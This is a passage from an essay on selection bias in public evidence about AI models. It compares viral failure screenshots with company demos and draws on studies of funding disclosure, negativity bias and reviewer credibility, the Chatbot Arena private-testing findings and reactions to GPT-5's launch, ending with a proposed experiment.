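The screenshot should have changed the viewer's opinion by about two points. Either error alone makes the change more than four times as large, and both together make it about 19 times as large. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the errors multiply regardless, because the second step enlarges whatever change the first produced. Correcting either error therefore removes most of the excess. A viewer who still thinks that a chatbot's spelling reveals its legal skill will change their opinion of that skill only a little if the screenshot hasn't changed their opinion of its spelling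 much.

Some viewers may also extend the failure to other AI systems. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found across 13 studies with 3,724 participants that people generalise the failures of AI in government services more broadly than the failures of human staff. They attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more similar to each other than humans are. Someone who thinks this way might watch an old voice model miscount the e's in "seventeen" and conclude that every chatbot is hopeless.

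None of these experiments tested viral screenshots, and none measured both errors in the same people. The experiments with Enke's numbers and the coloured balls did not involve AI. In those on mathematics, parenting and diagrams, the failures were chosen by researchers and shown to paid volunteers, not picked by a critic or company trying to make a point. The results make it likely that many viewers read too much into a viral failure, but they don't show how much.

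The effect probably also varies with what people already know about AI. In the diagram experiment, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less when the tool got easy diagrams wrong than when it got hard ones wrong, but only when it had made five errors. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a screenshot may most influence people who have seen little else of AI.

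## Do observers discount critics as much as companies?

Most people expect a company to show its product at its best. They may be slower to suspect a stranger who posts a chatbot's worst answer, although a screenshot of a failure can take just as many tries to get as a video of a success. Viewers who discount the company and trust the critic will think too little of the model, even if both sides tell the truth.

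No published experiment seems to have compared how much people discount an AI failure picked by a critic with how much they discount an AI success picked by a company, when both were picked in the same way. The nearest evidence, from research on medicine, book reviews, consumer ratings and statistics, conflicts.

### Drug companies and doctors

Doctors are good subjects for such research because they read evidence for a living and know that drug companies profit from favourable trials. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) had 269 American doctors each read three summaries of trials of invented drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a large drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no one as the funder. The doctors could tell rigorous trials from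 poor ones, but at any given level of rigour they were less willing to believe and act on a trial that a company had funded.

Kesselheim and colleagues worried about this because they thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder, the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard Law School reported. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* partly defends the doctors. A reader can't tell from a summary whether the sponsor withheld data or left unfavourable trials unpublished. If companies do this more than other funders, it is rational to trust their trials less, though nobody knows by how much. The funder's name then serves as a rough guide to how many results were hidden. Viral failures pose the same problem, because checking that a screenshot is genuine, like checking that a trial was rigorous, doesn't show how many other results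 went unseen.

Two European studies found no clear discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real trials that drug companies had funded and that favoured the drug. Naming the funder raised the doctors' confidence in the conclusion by 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Naming the authors' financial ties as well lowered it by 0.4 points compared with naming neither. Chance could explain both differences, but the researchers had planned the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one.

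In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 393 Dutch psychiatrists to rate one summary of an invented trial. Credibility averaged 4.64 out of 10 when a drug company had funded the trial and 4.76 when the summary mentioned no such funding. The data rule out a discount of more than about half a point. Yet when asked afterwards, they agreed strongly (8.0 out of 10) that a drug company can influence study results. Like many of Enke's participants, they knew about the problem but didn't apply that knowledge to the case they were judging.

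The difference may be that the Americans read three summaries with different funders, which drew attention to the funding, while the French and Dutch doctors read only one. If so, people will discount a company's demonstration more when they see it beside an independent test than when they see it alone. Investors in Koehler and Mercer's experiment likewise took a fund company's advertised results at face value until the advertisement made the selection obvious.

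Other psychological experiments suggest that people discount critics less than companies. Participants knew that scientists can be biased towards results that fit their own hypotheses, but they were no more sceptical of such results, even when they read about studies with a proven bias. They did take financial incentives into account. A critic who has argued for years that language models can't reason has a hypothesis to defend but may have no financial stake in it. People who think like these participants would therefore discount the company's video but not the critic's screenshot. This is the best available reason to expect unequal treatment, though the experiments concerned scientific studies.

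### Does criticism sound more credible?

Criticism may also make the critic seem more competent. In the early 1980s the psychologist Teresa Amabile showed 55 students excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same reviewer, according to The Dish (2014). She had removed the reviewer's name and edited each excerpt into a positive and a negative version. The students thought the negative reviewer was smarter and more competent, but less warm. According to the abstract of her 1983 paper, reprinted in *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, the negative reviewer seemed smarter and more competent even when independent judges rated the positive review as better.

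A critic can seem clever without being open about how they chose their examples. If viewers credit a harsh critic with unusual skill, they should expect that critic's best example to be strong. By Bryan Caplan's argument, a weak example should then make them doubt the critic's case.

Bad news may also sound truer than good news. In *Sad, thus true* (2009), the psychologist Benjamin Hilbig reported three experiments in which people judged the same fact in a positive or a negative form. In an example described in Pacific Standard's *Sad But True*, some participants read that 80% of German marriages last ten years or longer, and others read that 20% of couples divorce within ten years. People rated the divorce version as truer. By the same logic, "wrong on 5% of easy questions" might sound more believable than "right on 95%".

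Later results are mixed. Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Facts*, found the bias again in a survey experiment about statistics. But Jaffé and Greifeneder, in *Negative Is True Here and Now*, found no overall bias in a study whose method and analysis they had fixed before collecting data. They asked 134 people in Germany to judge 56 statistics, half of them in a negative form. On average, participants accepted 17.1 of the 28 negative statements and 17.4 of the 28 positive ones. They accepted slightly more negative than positive statements about Germany, a difference that chance could explain, and fewer about Ireland. In the researchers' first study, with 58 people, the bias had been large, at 56% against 44%.

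*Are Critics More Credible?* (Kim and Goodman, 2023), a working paper with twelve studies, found that people usually trust a negative consumer reviewer less, the opposite of Amabile's result. In one study, 347 students rated a reviewer's credibility at 3.60 on average when the reviewer gave a blender one star and 4.31 when the reviewer gave it five. Kim and Goodman argue that people expect praise, because most online reviews are positive, and distrust a reviewer who departs from the norm.

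They tested this with products and services that people expect others to criticise.

| What the review was about | Credibility of negative reviewer | Credibility of positive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries and chocolates | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Public parking and the motor vehicle office | 4.21 | 4.24 |

The penalty for criticism disappeared where people expected complaints. If this carries over to AI, how much observers discount critics depends on the audience. People who follow product launches may see a critic as a crank, while people who often see AI blunders in their feeds may find nothing odd in another post about one.

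The Dutch psychiatrists also discounted favourable results, but perhaps for a better reason. They rated a trial's credibility at 4.29 out of 10 when the new drug beat the established one, and at 5.10 when it didn't. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists knew journals publish favourable results more often. If so, they allowed for publication bias but ignored who had funded the trial. But the two versions of the trial also differed in the drug's side effects, which may have affected the ratings.

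### Twenty-seven tries at a leaderboard

Suspicion of companies has a factual basis. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, one of its examples showed the model decoding a cipher into a sentence about the three r's in "strawberry". Readers couldn't know how many other puzzles the company had considered.

The best-documented case of selection by developers concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score the models and rank them publicly. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only one version's score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic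 laboratories.

Even picking the highest-scoring of several identical models raises the published score, because each score depends partly on which users happened to vote. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two copies of the same model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

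Singh and colleagues report margins of error of about 21 points either way for the identical copies. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level by luck alone. Real differences between versions would add to this. They also simulated versions that differ, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so its size is uncertain. They don't know the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't say how much Meta gained.

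Choosing the best version isn't always misleading. A company that tests 27 versions and releases the best one has given its customers a better model, and only the part of the score that came from luck is false. But Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard wasn't guaranteed to be the one customers could use. They also accept that private testing has a legitimate use, which is letting companies try out unreleased models anonymously. They propose capping the number of versions, for example at three per company at a time, and requiring the site to publish every score.

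Several of these critics worked at Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclosed this. A reader who discounts every claim by a company with money at stake would have to discount this one too. The method is a more useful basis for judging the claim, because the critics described it and anyone able to enter two copies of a model could repeat the test.

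### GPT-5's first days

Critics' records are also uneven, so a viewer can know very different amounts about the search behind each example.

| Example | What the public knows about the number of tries |
|---|---|
| Llama 4's leaderboard entry | 27 private versions, which outsiders counted |
| Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 prompts, 2020 | 157 tests, plus an unknown number of discarded prompts |
| Rabe and colleagues' altered "strawberry" questions | "a few attempts" |
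| OpenAI's cipher example | nothing |
| A typical viral screenshot | nothing |

Critics, like companies, have reasons to prefer striking examples. Posts about absurd answers win attention, and a critic whose warnings seem to come true gains a reputation. The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is an example. OpenAI's Sam Altman had raised expectations beforehand, and at the launch he compared using the model to talking to an expert with a PhD. Gary Marcus wrote in *GPT-5*, a post from the following days, that users were sharing "the usual ridiculous errors" within hours of the launch. Some people online called the day "Gary Marcus Day".

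Marcus dismissed the praise from "a few influencers who praise every new model". He was right to, because praise from someone who would praise any model is no evidence of its quality. The same applies to people who post ridiculous errors after every release, and Marcus himself described the errors as much like those of earlier models.

A well-known critic also attracts reports of failures. A Tufts professor sent Marcus an example of GPT-5 going wrong on a simple chess problem, and an NBA president wrote that ChatGPT still failed two favourite test questions. People whose favourite questions GPT-5 had answered correctly had less reason to write to Marcus, so his collection would contain mostly failures even if every message were true.

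Marcus's own trial was more balanced. He reported that in about an hour with GPT-5, several of the first answers were right and the model "only fell apart altogether" when he tried images, but he didn't give the number of prompts. Others had pointed out that ChatGPT was still using an older model to make pictures, which Marcus considered a weak excuse for a product advertised so grandly. As with Husk's "seventeen" clip, the failures were good evidence about the product but poor evidence about the new model.

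He also wrote that he would have been impressed if GPT-5 had gone a week without users finding "boatloads" of ridiculous errors. He deserves credit for naming a result that would have changed his mind, but hardly any model could have achieved it. With so many people asking odd questions, even a model that rarely fails would have produced many such errors.

Some of the disappointment had little to do with mistakes on easy questions. Three thousand people signed a petition to get an older model back, which is evidence of what users preferred. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Hardly anyone could have measured a failure rate in that time, so the bettors were probably reacting to a launch that fell short of their expectations. Marcus also noted that GPT-5 scored below a rival, Grok 4, on ARC-AGI-2.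 This was better evidence than the screenshots because both models took the same test, and nobody had chosen its questions to embarrass GPT-5.

Critics also scrutinized an example that OpenAI had chosen as a success. At the launch event for GPT-5, the company had the model build a demonstration of the Bernoulli effect, a principle of how fluids flow. Users of Hacker News picked the demonstration apart, and critics passed it on as a failure.

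### Two arguments for trusting critics more

One argument for discounting companies more heavily is that they have far more money at stake. Marcus wondered in the same post whether OpenAI could sustain a valuation of $300 billion to $500 billion, and no critic has a comparable financial interest in a screenshot. Companies can also pay for a longer search, so a marketing team can record a hundred attempts at a demonstration, while a hobbyist may give up after five. When the number of attempts is unknown, observers can reasonably assume that the richer party made more.

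A viral failure usually comes from a whole crowd of people trying prompts, which may be a far wider search than any company's. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a new model one odd question on the day of its release, and the model fails one in 1,000. About 100 people will get a wrong answer, and each can truthfully say that it happened on the first try. For someone who sees one of their posts, the relevant number of tries is 100,000, because the other 99,900 people had nothing funny to share. The post therefore needs a larger discount than a company's video of the best of ten attempts, even though the person who posted it was honest and had no money at stake.

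A first-try failure keeps nearly all its weight as evidence only if the viewer would have heard the result either way, for example from a critic they already followed who always reported the outcome.

Another argument is that anyone can check a critic's work. The screenshot usually shows the prompt, so a doubter can try it. This protects against forgery and one-off accidents, which is an advantage over a company's private leaderboard tests.

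But rerunning a prompt shows only whether the failure recurs, not how many other prompts the critic tried before finding it. Suppose a strong model consistently fails one question in 1,000, a weak model consistently fails one in 20, and a critic tries 2,000 questions. The critic will almost certainly find a failure in the weak model and has an 86% chance of finding one in the strong model. If a reader then reruns the critic's question ten times and gets ten wrong answers, the failure is real. But it still favours the hypothesis that the model is weak by only about 1.16 to 1, the same as before the reruns, because either model would repeat any failure the critic found. To learn more, the reader would have to ask different questions.

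Once a product is on sale, customers can also check the company's demonstration by giving the product the same task. They can't repeat the earlier private testing, such as Meta's tests of 27 versions. The main objection to secrecy is that it hides the number of tries, and this applies equally to a critic who deletes the right answers.

Motive also affects the chance that someone is lying. Companies have more to gain from faking a demonstration, but also more to lose if they are caught. Anonymous posters have little to lose, and Google's complaint about fake AI Overview screenshots shows that some of them do fake failures. Once an example is known to be genuine, the discount should depend on how many tries it took and how carefully someone chose the questions. A company or critic that picks 200 questions at random and publishes every answer deserves more trust than one that posts a single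 example without explanation.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would randomly vary whether participants see a critic's example or a company's, and what they are told about how it was selected. Participants would first learn that a new chatbot is equally likely to be strong, answering 80% of a set of questions correctly, or weak, answering 20% correctly. Some would then see a wrong answer posted by a critic, and others a right answer posted by the company. Under either answer, a note would state that the poster asked only this question, or that the poster asked five and picked the answer that best supported their side.

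These numbers make the two sides exact mirror images, so Bayes' rule gives a correct response for each group.

| Belief that the chatbot is strong | Poster asked one question | Poster picked from five |
|---|---|---|
| After the company's right answer | 80% | 60% |
| After the critic's wrong answer | 20% | 40% |

Learning that the answer was one of five should move people 20 points back towards 50% for both the company and the critic. If it moved them 20 points for the company but only five for the critic, they would be discounting the company correctly and the critic too little.

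Two more groups should see the same answers without being told anything about selection, to show what people assume by default. If they already suspect that the company picked its best answer, their belief after its success will be closer to 60% than to 80%. If they take the critic's failure at face value, their belief will stay near 20%.

The design should also include a company that admits a failure and a critic who concedes a success. Without these groups, researchers couldn't tell distrust of companies from a tendency to believe bad news.

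The experiment would have to be large. If participants' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the four groups in the table alone would need about 3,100 people to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two discounts. Barnett and colleagues had 723 participants in the Stick Contest. Researchers could also ask participants beforehand what they think of AI, and afterwards which of several answers they would send to a friend. This would measure how much people's existing views influence which examples they share, as they may have done with GPT-5.
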